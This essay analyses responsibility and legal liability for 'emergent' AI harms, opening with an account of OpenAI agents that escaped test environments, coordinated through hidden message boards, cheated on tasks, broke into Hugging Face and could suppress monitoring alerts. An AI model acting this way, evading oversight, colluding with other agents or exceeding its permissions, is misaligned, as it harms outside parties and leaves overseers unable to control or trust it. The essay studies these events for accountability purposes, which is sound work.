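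Some of the state's material does little to show what OpenAI should have expected in July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also cites an October disclosure that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. That may bear on whether OpenAI is safe now, but the disclosure came after the attack. The complaint's introduction quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but it gives no date for the quotes, and they are very general as a warning about this attack.

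OpenAI has reportedly admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the figure that has attracted the most attention. IBTimes UK stresses that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Their dates and severity matter more than the total. Thirty serious escapes before July would refute the claim that the coincidence was rare, while 80 minor ones discovered in a later search would weaken it much less.

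The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved. No court had ruled on them when the suit was reported.

OpenAI has answered mainly outside court. Its spokesman told CBS News that the suit seems to pick on OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. This may have some force as a complaint about fairness, but it helps the state argue that the danger was foreseeable, because a competent developer should know about a danger that every major laboratory has identified. The reply would be stronger if the other laboratories had identified the problem only after July, but the spokesman didn't say when they had.

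The company has also called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No human directed the attack, so the behaviour was unprogrammed, but we need the dated list to judge whether anyone should have expected it.

### A verdict for each part

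Each verdict below is based on what was known on the date of the event. "High" confidence means the conclusion would still hold if OpenAI's report turned out to be incomplete.

| Part | Verdict | Confidence | What it rests on | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first message board, in May | Collective and unanticipated, and probably hard to foresee | Medium | OpenAI's account alone | A risk assessment from before May that mentions agents communicating through shared services |
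| The cheating | Unprogrammed but foreseeable, and expected in general | High | OpenAI's account, the independent investigation and years of earlier research | Almost nothing now in dispute |
| The July message board | Collective, but foreseeable after 27 June | High | OpenAI's admission about June, and independent evidence of the July board | Records showing that responders in June had seen only unexplained traffic |
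| Leaving the test environment again | Foreseeable by 7 July, although the particular weakness was not | High | OpenAI's admissions | A realistic test of the rebuilt environment, before 7 July, that the same agents failed to escape |
| Breaking into an outside company | Foreseeable as a kind of harm | Medium | OpenAI's account of May, and untested allegations about June | Proof that staff learned of the earlier misuse of outsiders' systems only after the attack |
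| The cooperation of about 700 agents | Collective and unanticipated, and probably hard to foresee at that scale | Medium | The independent investigation, and Cotra's surprise | Logs showing that hundreds of agents had already worked together on the June board |
| Resuming the tests on 7 July | A design decision that exposed others to a foreseeable risk; whether it was an accepted tradeoff is unknown | High on the first point, none on the second | OpenAI's account, which does not name who decided or what they had read | The approval for the restart, and any message about the June board sent to the people who gave it |

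## What emergence does to moral responsibility

Two parts of the Hugging Face attack, the first message board and the cooperation of about 700 agents, were probably hard to foresee. If nobody at OpenAI could have expected them, it isn't obvious that anyone is morally responsible for them. When a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, philosophers call it a *responsibility gap*. They have argued for more than twenty years about whether such gaps exist.

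### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals tell the owner what to expect. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because nobody expects candles to explode. Both judgments depend on control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

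Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that the lift was following and could not have predicted the delay. The argument can be set out in three lines:

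1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't foresee or control what it does.
3. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

To support the second premise, Matthias describes how programmers lose control in stages. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can inspect it. Someone who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If a machine goes on learning while in use, its designer has to permit mistakes, because the machine learns from them. This last stage applies less to most chatbots, whose parameters stay fixed between updates, so their developers can test the same version that customers will use.

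Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the work. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument in 2007 to conclude that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no human can be responsible for what they do (according to Johnson 2014, *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*). So a company that says nobody could be responsible for its product's behaviour may be giving a reason not to release the product.

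### The particular act and the kind of act

Another of Matthias's examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that changes its walk to save battery power, learns to gallop, and injures a small child. He asks whether this was an unforeseeable development for which nobody is responsible.

Nobody could have predicted that the robot would gallop into that child on that afternoon. But a competent toy maker should expect a robot that keeps changing its walk to move dangerously at times, and should expect children to be nearby. The maker could limit the robot's speed even if it had never thought of galloping.

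Both premises therefore have two readings, depending on whether they concern the particular act or the kind of act.

| What the maker must foresee and control | Is it necessary for responsibility? | Do makers of learning machines lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| The particular act | No | Usually |
| The kind of act | Plausibly | Sometimes, but often not |

Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge is responsible for the crash without knowing which car a brick will hit. The first premise, that responsibility requires foresight, is therefore false if it means foreseeing the particular act. It is more plausible if it means foreseeing the kind of act, but then the second premise, that nobody could foresee what the system would do, is often false. Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible follows only when nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

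He comes close to this distinction in two footnotes. In one, he grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". In the other, he accepts that makers can predict their machines' behaviour statistically. He replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle responsibility. But a restaurant that knows 3% of its oysters will make people ill can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones.

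Calling a behaviour unprogrammed supports the second premise only for particular acts. Even if nobody anticipated the behaviour, the kind of harm it caused may still have been foreseeable.

People can also be responsible for a harm without deserving blame. Matthias describes a program that checks patients for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care to avoid false alarms. They couldn't know which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but they had accepted that some would. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms if users know the program's limits. It seems more accurate to say that the programmer is responsible for the tradeoff but has a good defence for it.

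### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

One reply to Matthias bases responsibility on the earlier decision to build, release or use the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, compares this to the decision to drive made by a man with epilepsy, who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure. On this view, he is still responsible for the injury, whether or not he deserves punishment, because he chose to drive knowing that he might have a seizure.

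The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. He doesn't know when or where it will make a mistake, but he knows, or should know, that it may kill civilians.

This reply can pick out the wrong person, however. The chapter names the user as the most obvious culprit, and treats the occupant of a self-driving car like the commander. But the occupant has probably never seen the manufacturer's test results and may have relied on its assurances. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) warns that the human nearest to a failure can be blamed for things they could hardly know about or control. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) complains that AI companies encourage this. One of its examples is the small notice telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes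 and that they should check important information. The notice is useful, but it doesn't give users the means to check an answer about an unfamiliar illness, and the company still chose to provide a product that answers such questions.

Tracing a harm to a risky decision doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Car manufacturers know that people will die in their cars, but most of us don't think they should stop making them. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think that nobody is to blame for some of the harms these machines cause, and that blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They see the real problem as whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. An investigator should therefore ask how large the risk seemed at release, who bore it,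 and what anyone gained from taking it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when the consequences were unforeseeable. A driver who knows he has epilepsy is responsible if he has a seizure at the wheel, but a driver whose first seizure comes without warning may not be.

### Duties that survive a real surprise

Even that second driver must stop if he can, help the cyclist, and see a doctor before driving again. Developers have similar duties. Johnson cites Nagenborg and colleagues, who argue that engineers would seriously breach their professional duties if they refused responsibility for machines they couldn't control, as they would with any other risky product.

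Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, supports this with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose you have good reason to take your children to the beach today, but can't. Your reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. In the same way, once a harm has happened, a developer's reason to prevent it becomes a reason to stop it happening again and explain it to the victims.

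Suppose a robot dog runs into a child on Monday, and its maker could not have foreseen anything like it. If another child gets hurt on Friday because the maker ignored the first report, the maker is to blame for the second injury. It may also be to blame if it gave parents no way to report the first injury. Matthias notes that the creator of an autonomous agent may not learn of a fault until long afterwards. With software, the delay depends partly on how the developer records and reviews what its agents do. Any excuse OpenAI has for its agents' first message board doesn't cover the weeks the board stayed open after staff saw signs of it.

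### Doubts about whether the gap exists or matters

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt, but a victim may need to know who is responsible before that happens.

Peter Königs (2022) takes a middle position, and Champagne (2025) quotes him at length to attack it in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. Königs grants that responsibility gaps may arise, but only where nobody was careless or malicious, and thinks we need not worry much about them. He argues that a negligent engineer remains blameworthy however autonomous the machine is, in answer to the usual worry that people will take less care if nobody is responsible for the results.

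Champagne argues that this position contradicts itself, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it is a problem, just as calling something a calamity implies that it bothers someone. This objection settles very little, since Königs could describe the same cases in other words. Kiener more usefully says that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. No human is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap because nobody thinks a human needs to be.

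*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two reasons why people might need someone to be responsible for a harm that was a real surprise, which are to prevent a repetition and to affirm the victim's worth. It argues that neither strictly requires someone to punish, since a programmer can repair the system and a funeral can honour the dead. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) goes further and says that some responsibility gaps are welcome. These are fair points about punishment, but somebody must still have the job of making the repair, and the victim's family may still want to know why the machine was on sale.

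Champagne also argues that a truly autonomous robot would break the link with its makers completely. If it spontaneously murdered people, he writes, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it. He accepts that no such robot exists yet. In existing systems, even behaviour that astonishes experts can depend heavily on what the makers did, as Betley's comparison of insecure and secure code showed.

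### Too many responsible people

Kiener claims that AI harms usually leave us with too much responsibility instead of too little. He means responsibility in the sense of *answerability*, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it has harmed. In his view, a person who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it if they had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

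His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. If the driver said it had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again. They are entitled to hear what happened and how he tried to avoid it, even if his answer is short and they already know he wasn't at fault.

Kiener imagines a self-driving car that skids in fog. Carol, an engineer, wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, had fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks both must answer for all of it, since one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Testers, regulators and executives may have to answer too.

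Kiener argues that this creates a practical dilemma: nobody can call everyone to account, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. The second half seems overstated, because Kiener himself allows that people with a higher degree of responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. An investigator therefore has a reason to begin with the people who knew most and could most easily have prevented the harm, even though this leaves many others out.

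Kiener's view doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for surprising behaviour, and he doesn't claim that it does. He thinks a good system of answerability would leave little need for blame unless the answers revealed a fault. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers on responsibility gaps often talk past one another because they don't spell out their assumptions. Kiener and Matthias may be an example, since there can be nobody to blame for a harm even when dozens of people owe an explanation for it.

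Kiener's definition is hard to apply because the "type of harm" can be described broadly or narrowly. If the type is "injury to a user", every chatbot developer had a duty to guard against it, and almost no harm counts as a surprise. If it is "advice to poison a husband, caused by training on faulty code", nobody had such a duty in January 2025. Any claim that a kind of harm was foreseeable has the same problem. A sensible rule is to choose a description from which a careful developer could have worked out what to do. For example, a developer could respond to the risk that "the robot may run into a child at speed" by limiting its speed, but "something may go wrong" is too vague to act on.

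### What survives of Matthias's case

Matthias is right about some harms. One is the imaginary case from January 2025 in which a chatbot fine-tuned on faulty code tells a bored teenager to take an overdose. Suppose the company had checked a reasonable sample of the code without discovering that it was faulty, and had tested whether the chatbot still refused dangerous requests. Suppose it also withdrew the chatbot within the hour and published what it knew. It would be unfair to blame anyone at the company for the first harm, and calling the behaviour emergent would be part of a truthful explanation.

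This excuse holds only if the kind of harm was unforeseeable, tests that a careful developer would have run missed it, and the company acted quickly once it knew. The release must also have been reasonable for a company that knew new models tend to surprise people, because the company controls how many people first encounter an unexpected behaviour. If it releases a chatbot to 500 million people in one day instead of to 5,000 volunteers, it is responsible for much of the difference in the scale of the harm, even if the behaviour itself was unforeseeable.

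A company that claims this excuse needs evidence, especially a dated record of its tests. Without a record, outsiders can't distinguish behaviour that careful testing missed from behaviour that nobody tested for. Of the four states of mind, only this one clears the developer of blame, so companies have a motive to claim it.

A company with a complete excuse still has to answer the victims' questions and repair what it can. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss. That seems fair when a public agency loses its own equipment, but less fair when a company profits and a stranger is harmed.

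### How the word can hide people

Most companies that call a harm emergent will not meet all those conditions, but the word can still draw attention away from their staff. Porter and colleagues explain one way this happens. "Responsible" can mean that someone caused an event, had the job of preventing it, is legally liable for it, or is morally to blame for it. "The model was responsible for the bad advice" is true in the first sense but false in the last, since on the usual view, which they share, present AI systems aren't moral agents. They note that people can exploit this ambiguity to avoid liability or blame.

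In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum, 2022) argues that all four still apply to machine learning. A claim of emergence can strengthen each of them.

| Nissenbaum's barrier | What it means | How "it emerged" can strengthen it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
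| Many hands | So many people contributed that nobody seems responsible | "It came from the interaction of many parts" | Who was in charge of how the parts interacted? |
| Bugs | People treat faults as a natural hazard of software | "Models sometimes do this" | How often, and who decided that this was acceptable? |
| Blaming the computer | The machine takes the place of a culprit | "The agent decided to do it" | Who gave the agent the ability and permission? |
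| Ownership without liability | A firm claims the product and its profits but not the harm | "Nobody built this behaviour" | Would the firm take credit if the behaviour were useful? |

A good test of whether a company is sincere in blaming emergence for a harm is whether it also takes credit for emergent skills. A company that presents a model's unprogrammed skill at mathematics as its own achievement can't consistently disown the model's flattery by saying that nobody programmed it.

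People can be responsible for a harm even when it has many causes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was unstable. No single failure explains the disaster. Each person's share of the responsibility was hard to work out, but several people were plainly responsible.

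*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes a more deliberate evasion. People launder their agency when they hand a decision to a technology and let it obscure their own responsibility for the result. A manager might choose software that ranks staff for dismissal and then tell those who lose their jobs that the algorithm picked them. This is laundering if she uses the algorithm to avoid accounting for her choice of software and its results. Using the software isn't laundering in itself, because she could still defend both. A company can use "it emerged" in the same way after a harm, if it offers the phrase as the whole explanation and refuses to discuss the reward or the decision to launch.

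The company may reply that it can't explain because nobody understands the model. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people build software for a purpose and make choices and assumptions along the way, all of which others can examine even when the machinery is complicated. He thinks that when a system seems impossible to understand, the cause is often who has the power to decide how it is used and what outsiders may see. He is right about purposes, tests and permissions, but less convincing about why a model gave one particular answer, which its own developers may be unable to explain. Still, an investigator can usually judge the developer's conduct without knowing why the model gave that answer.

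### Safety is an emergent property too

Engineers who study accidents use "emergent" in a way that gives designers more work. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, because safety depends on how the valve works with the pumps, the alarms, the operators and the managers who set the maintenance budget. An accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

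Leveson concludes that designers must control the interactions as well as the parts. They have to decide which combinations the system must never reach, set limits to prevent them, and check that the limits still work as people and equipment change. Emergence in this collective sense is therefore something that somebody has to manage. A company that says, "Each component passed its tests, but the harm emerged from their interaction," has explained why testing the components was not enough.

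In OpenAI's July experiments, a package service, a shared login, persistent agents and unsolvable tasks might each have looked tolerable alone. Leveson's approach would require someone to ask before the run what thousands of such agents could do together, and to have the authority to stop them. That person might well have failed to imagine the message board, but could still have prevented it by requiring that agents have no shared place to write.

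### Whether wording changes who gets the blame

The claim that this kind of language misleads people is psychological and needs experimental evidence. One of the best-known experiments concerns credit for a work of art. In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for about $432,000. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan (2020) first found that people differ in how humanlike they think AI is, and that these differences correlate with their views on who deserves credit and responsibility. They then described the AI to some participants as a tool that an artist used and to others as an agent that created the work.

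The wording affected how humanlike the AI seemed to participants and how they divided responsibility among the people involved. When the AI was described as an agent, they assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the people who had developed the technology. The increase for developers suggests that talk of autonomous machines does not excuse everyone involved. It may protect a company that uses an AI system but expose the company that built it to more blame.

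The experiment involved art, and nobody had been hurt. It also tested "tool" against "agent", not "emergent", which describes the behaviour and need not make the AI sound like a person. A direct test would give three groups the same account of a harm, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to stop taking medicine. One group would read that the behaviour "emerged during training", another that it "resulted from training on user ratings", and the third would get no explanation. All three would then rate how much blame the company deserves and how foreseeable the harm was. If the first group rated the harm as less foreseeable than the third did, that would support the critics' suspicion about the word.

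### Public blame as evidence

People also blame AI systems without encouragement from companies. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that investigators should learn from this blame instead of dismissing it. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible and that blaming one can shield executives, but they think the form of the blame is a sign of where the larger system of people and technology failed.

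Killoran and Park distinguish three forms. In *ignorance*, people say they don't know how the system works, which suggests somebody failed to explain it. In *diminished control*, they say they couldn't change what it decided, which suggests the design took authority away from people who needed it. In *condemnation*, they say it should never have been able to do such a thing, which suggests it broke a shared moral standard. Killoran and Park connect each form with possible failures by designers, by the organisations that use the systems, and by regulators.

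Sorting complaints this way could be useful early in an investigation. If hundreds of nurses complain that they couldn't override a program, investigators should check the override before studying the program's parameters. But the article doesn't test the method it proposes. To test it, researchers could sort the complaints about a number of incidents before anyone had investigated them, then see how often the categories matched the investigators' findings. Public anger also depends on what people can see, so they won't complain about a reward they have never heard of.

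Companies can also distort the evidence that public blame provides. If a company first says that the behaviour emerged and that nobody fully understands these systems, many people will repeat that they don't know how the system works. An investigator would then classify their complaints as ignorance and conclude that better explanations are needed, even if the company had known about the harm and accepted it. Investigators should therefore collect what people said before the company gave its account.

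## What emergence does to legal liability

A court can order a company to compensate a victim without finding anyone morally to blame, so a responsibility gap need not leave the victim uncompensated. The law has no special rule for emergent behaviour. The term matters because several ordinary rules depend on whether a harm was foreseeable or a defect discoverable, and a company that calls a behaviour emergent is usually suggesting that it could not have foreseen the harm or discovered the defect.

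### The kind of harm and the way it happened

In most English-speaking countries, someone who sues for *negligence* must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

That last rule comes from *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship of that name had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited floating cotton waste, which lit the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The defendants could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. The Privy Council therefore held on appeal that they did not have to pay for the fire damage.

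Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords showed how broadly the rule applies. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside, and it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him severely. The Lords held that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. It was easy to foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have predicted an explosion.

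The outcome then depends on how the court describes the kind of harm. If the court in *Hughes* had described the Edinburgh boy's harm as "injury by explosion", he would have lost. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, an English court took the narrower approach. A lid had slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later because of a chemical reaction that nobody knew about. A splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the burned worker got no compensation. Lawyers have had trouble reconciling the two decisions ever since.

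Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to shorten its waiting lists, and the agent cancels the appointment of a diabetic patient who then becomes seriously ill. The developer says the cancellation was emergent behaviour.

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable? | What a careful developer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does something harmful | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| The agent cancels appointments that patients still need | Yes | Make it ask a member of staff before it cancels |
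| The agent works out who tends to arrive late and cancels this patient's appointment on a Tuesday | No | Nothing, because nobody could have known |

The middle description is the useful one because a developer could have acted on it. It is useful in judging moral responsibility for the same reason.

The choice of description also affects whether the developer is judged to have taken reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula: a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose the hospital's agent could go wrong in 50 different ways, each with a 0.1% chance of happening in a year and each causing $1 million of harm. Making the agent ask before it cancels would prevent all of them and cost $20,000 a year. That looks wasteful if only one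 failure is considered, because its expected loss is $1,000 a year, but the expected loss from all 50 is $50,000. The developer may therefore have been careless even if this particular failure was extremely unlikely.

Foreseeability also depends on the evidence presented. The Privy Council held in the first case that the *Wagon Mound* fire was unforeseeable. In 1966 it heard a second case, brought by the owners of two ships at the wharf, and held that the same fire was foreseeable, so the defendants lost. The trial judge in the second case had found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The wharf's owners had little reason to press this point in the first case, because they had let the welding continue and might have been blamed themselves.

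### Calo's worry and Balkin's reply

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Calo (2015) argues that emergence would strain liability rules. By emergence he means "unpredictably useful behavior", such as a robot solving a problem in a way no human would have thought of. He prefers the word to "autonomy", which suggests that the robot decides things. He worries that people will build such systems because they are unpredictable, and that some will then hurt somebody in a way that "legitimately" surprises everyone involved. There would be a victim but nobody to whom the law could attribute the harm. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, would not fully solve this because, as Calo points out, the injury usually still has to be foreseeable.

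He also thinks emergence could weaken a rule that helps victims who don't know what went wrong. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, the passer-by doesn't have to prove carelessness, because such accidents don't normally happen without it. Instead, the warehouse's owner has to explain what happened. But the rule applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. If a hospital patient were injured after being treated by several robots from different makers, it might be impossible to show that anyone had exclusive control.

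Two pricing programs once drove the price of a book on Amazon up to $23.6 million. The case has been used as an early warning about emergent behaviour, but it isn't a very good example of an unforeseeable harm. Suppose one program always charges 27% more than its rival, while the rival always charges 0.2% less than the first. Each round raises both prices by about 27%, so a $50 book passes $20 million after 55 rounds. Perhaps neither seller expected this, and neither program would have done it alone. But anyone who saw both rules could have calculated the price rise, and a seller who saw only one of them could still have set a maximum price.

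In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) replied that emergence is a legal problem only because the law has no easy answer to who should pay. He accepts that foreseeability may be a problem. Some kind of injury is always foreseeable when somebody introduces a new technology, but how and when it will happen may not be, particularly to each of the many people who might be sued, such as the owner, the retailer and the programmers. Unpredictability also comes from these people's continual updates and additions to the system, as well as from the machine's own learning.

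The difficulty seems to lie more in deciding who should have foreseen an injury. *Hughes* already covers injuries that happen in unexpected ways, but it doesn't settle which of six companies should have foreseen one. Balkin mentions liability without fault as the traditional solution, but warns that it could discourage innovation and may be unsuitable for criminal law. He also predicts that people will emphasise emergence when their systems do harm and play it down when they can claim a benefit.

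### How broadly a court should describe an AI harm

More recent writers have concentrated on how generally courts should describe a harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks existing negligence law can handle AI harms. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Foreseeability is mainly a problem for alignment failures, because experts constantly warn about them but can rarely say which one will occur. Lior argues that courts should describe these harms in general terms, because companies sell the technology knowing that the problem is inherent in it, and a narrower description would let them escape liability altogether. American law leaves courts free to do this, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law,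 tells judges and juries to rely on their "judgment and common sense".

Her argument from deterrence is good up to a point. A company that pays only for the failures it predicted has a reason not to predict many. But she supports the broad description with a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world, and the developer of a booking agent can't work out what to fix from such a general warning. Even if a court accepted that description, the claimant would still have to prove a lack of reasonable care, which requires a description specific enough to suggest a precaution.

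In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft article, Rane argues that ordinary users predict an AI's behaviour badly because they expect it to act like a person. Developers could foresee much more if they spent time and money on testing, but at present they have the least incentive to do so. She wants each party's responsibility to depend on what it knew about the system's tendencies and how diligently it had tried to find out. A developer could defend itself by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, or by having independent testers try a representative sample of real uses.

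This would give companies a reason to keep the dated records that investigators need. It could also discourage thorough testing, since the results are evidence of what the company knew. The law partly avoids this problem by judging developers on what they should have known, so ignorance is no excuse if a competent developer would have run the test. Rane would go further and have regulators require the testing and publish the results.

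She also cites a case in which Tesla tried to shift responsibility for foreseeing harm onto the user. It argued that a driver using its Autopilot system should have been watching the road and prevented a fatal crash, but the jury disagreed.

### Defective designs

Victims can also sue under *strict product liability*, which concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. A claimant may argue that one item was made incorrectly, that the design was dangerous, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Harmful behaviour that comes from training normally counts as a design problem, because every copy of a model has the same parameters.

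The usual American test for a design defect compares the product with a safer alternative. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For a flattering chatbot, the alternative might be a version trained with less weight on user ratings. The claimant would need to show that this version flattered people less and was still useful. The most convincing way would be to test one design decision at a time, as an engineer investigating the cause would.

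California law is more favourable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court gave them two ways to establish a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court said that a jury may use hindsight when weighing those benefits and risks. Hindsight bias is a reason to distrust an investigator's opinion about what a company knew, but under this second test the jury is judging the design and need not consider what its makers expected.

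Even in California, since *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), a claim that a maker failed to warn of a danger succeeds only if the danger was known or knowable from the science of the time. Someone harmed by emergent misalignment in January 2025 would therefore have had a weak failure-to-warn claim and perhaps a stronger claim about the design.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 still governs older ones. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, and a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

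In judging a product's safety, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. One of the explanatory recitals before the articles states more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes very close to rejecting "it emerged" as a defence. Recitals don't create rules by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

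The new directive keeps two defences that a company might connect with emergence. The first protects manufacturers from liability for defects that appeared only after a product left their hands, as when a shop stores food badly. This defence no longer applies where the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still within the manufacturer's control, or where the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. A company that can change its chatbot every week could hardly claim that the fault arose later and was beyond its control.

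The second defence, which is more important here, lets a maker escape liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the 1985 directive, the European Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible at the time. Under the new directive, the relevant knowledge also includes what science discovers while the maker keeps control of the product.

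Emergent misalignment shows how hard this defence may be to use. Nobody knew about it in January 2025, so a developer could say that the defect was undiscoverable. But Betley's team found it with a few simple questions and no new equipment, so a claimant could reply that the defect was discoverable even though nobody had discovered it yet. The right question will reveal almost any bad behaviour in a language model, so a court that read "could be discovered" literally would nearly always reject the defence. A court that also asked whether anyone had a reason to ask that question would be applying a test much closer to negligence. The directive's articles don't settle which reading is right.

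Companies also say that nobody can explain why a model did something, but in a European court this could help the claimant. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

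Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to sue under some other law. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

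Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and their rules will not be identical. They may keep existing laws that make companies pay even for undiscoverable defects if they notify the European Commission by that date. They may also introduce new laws of this kind for particular types of product. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow companies to use undiscoverability as a defence for any product. A developer whose system causes harm through an undiscoverable defect might therefore owe nothing in one country and full compensation in another, so anyone judging a European case has to read the national statute as well as the directive.

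### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The legislators acted even though no defendant was known to have won with this argument, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before they voted. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a reduced fare for his grandmother's funeral. The airline said that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

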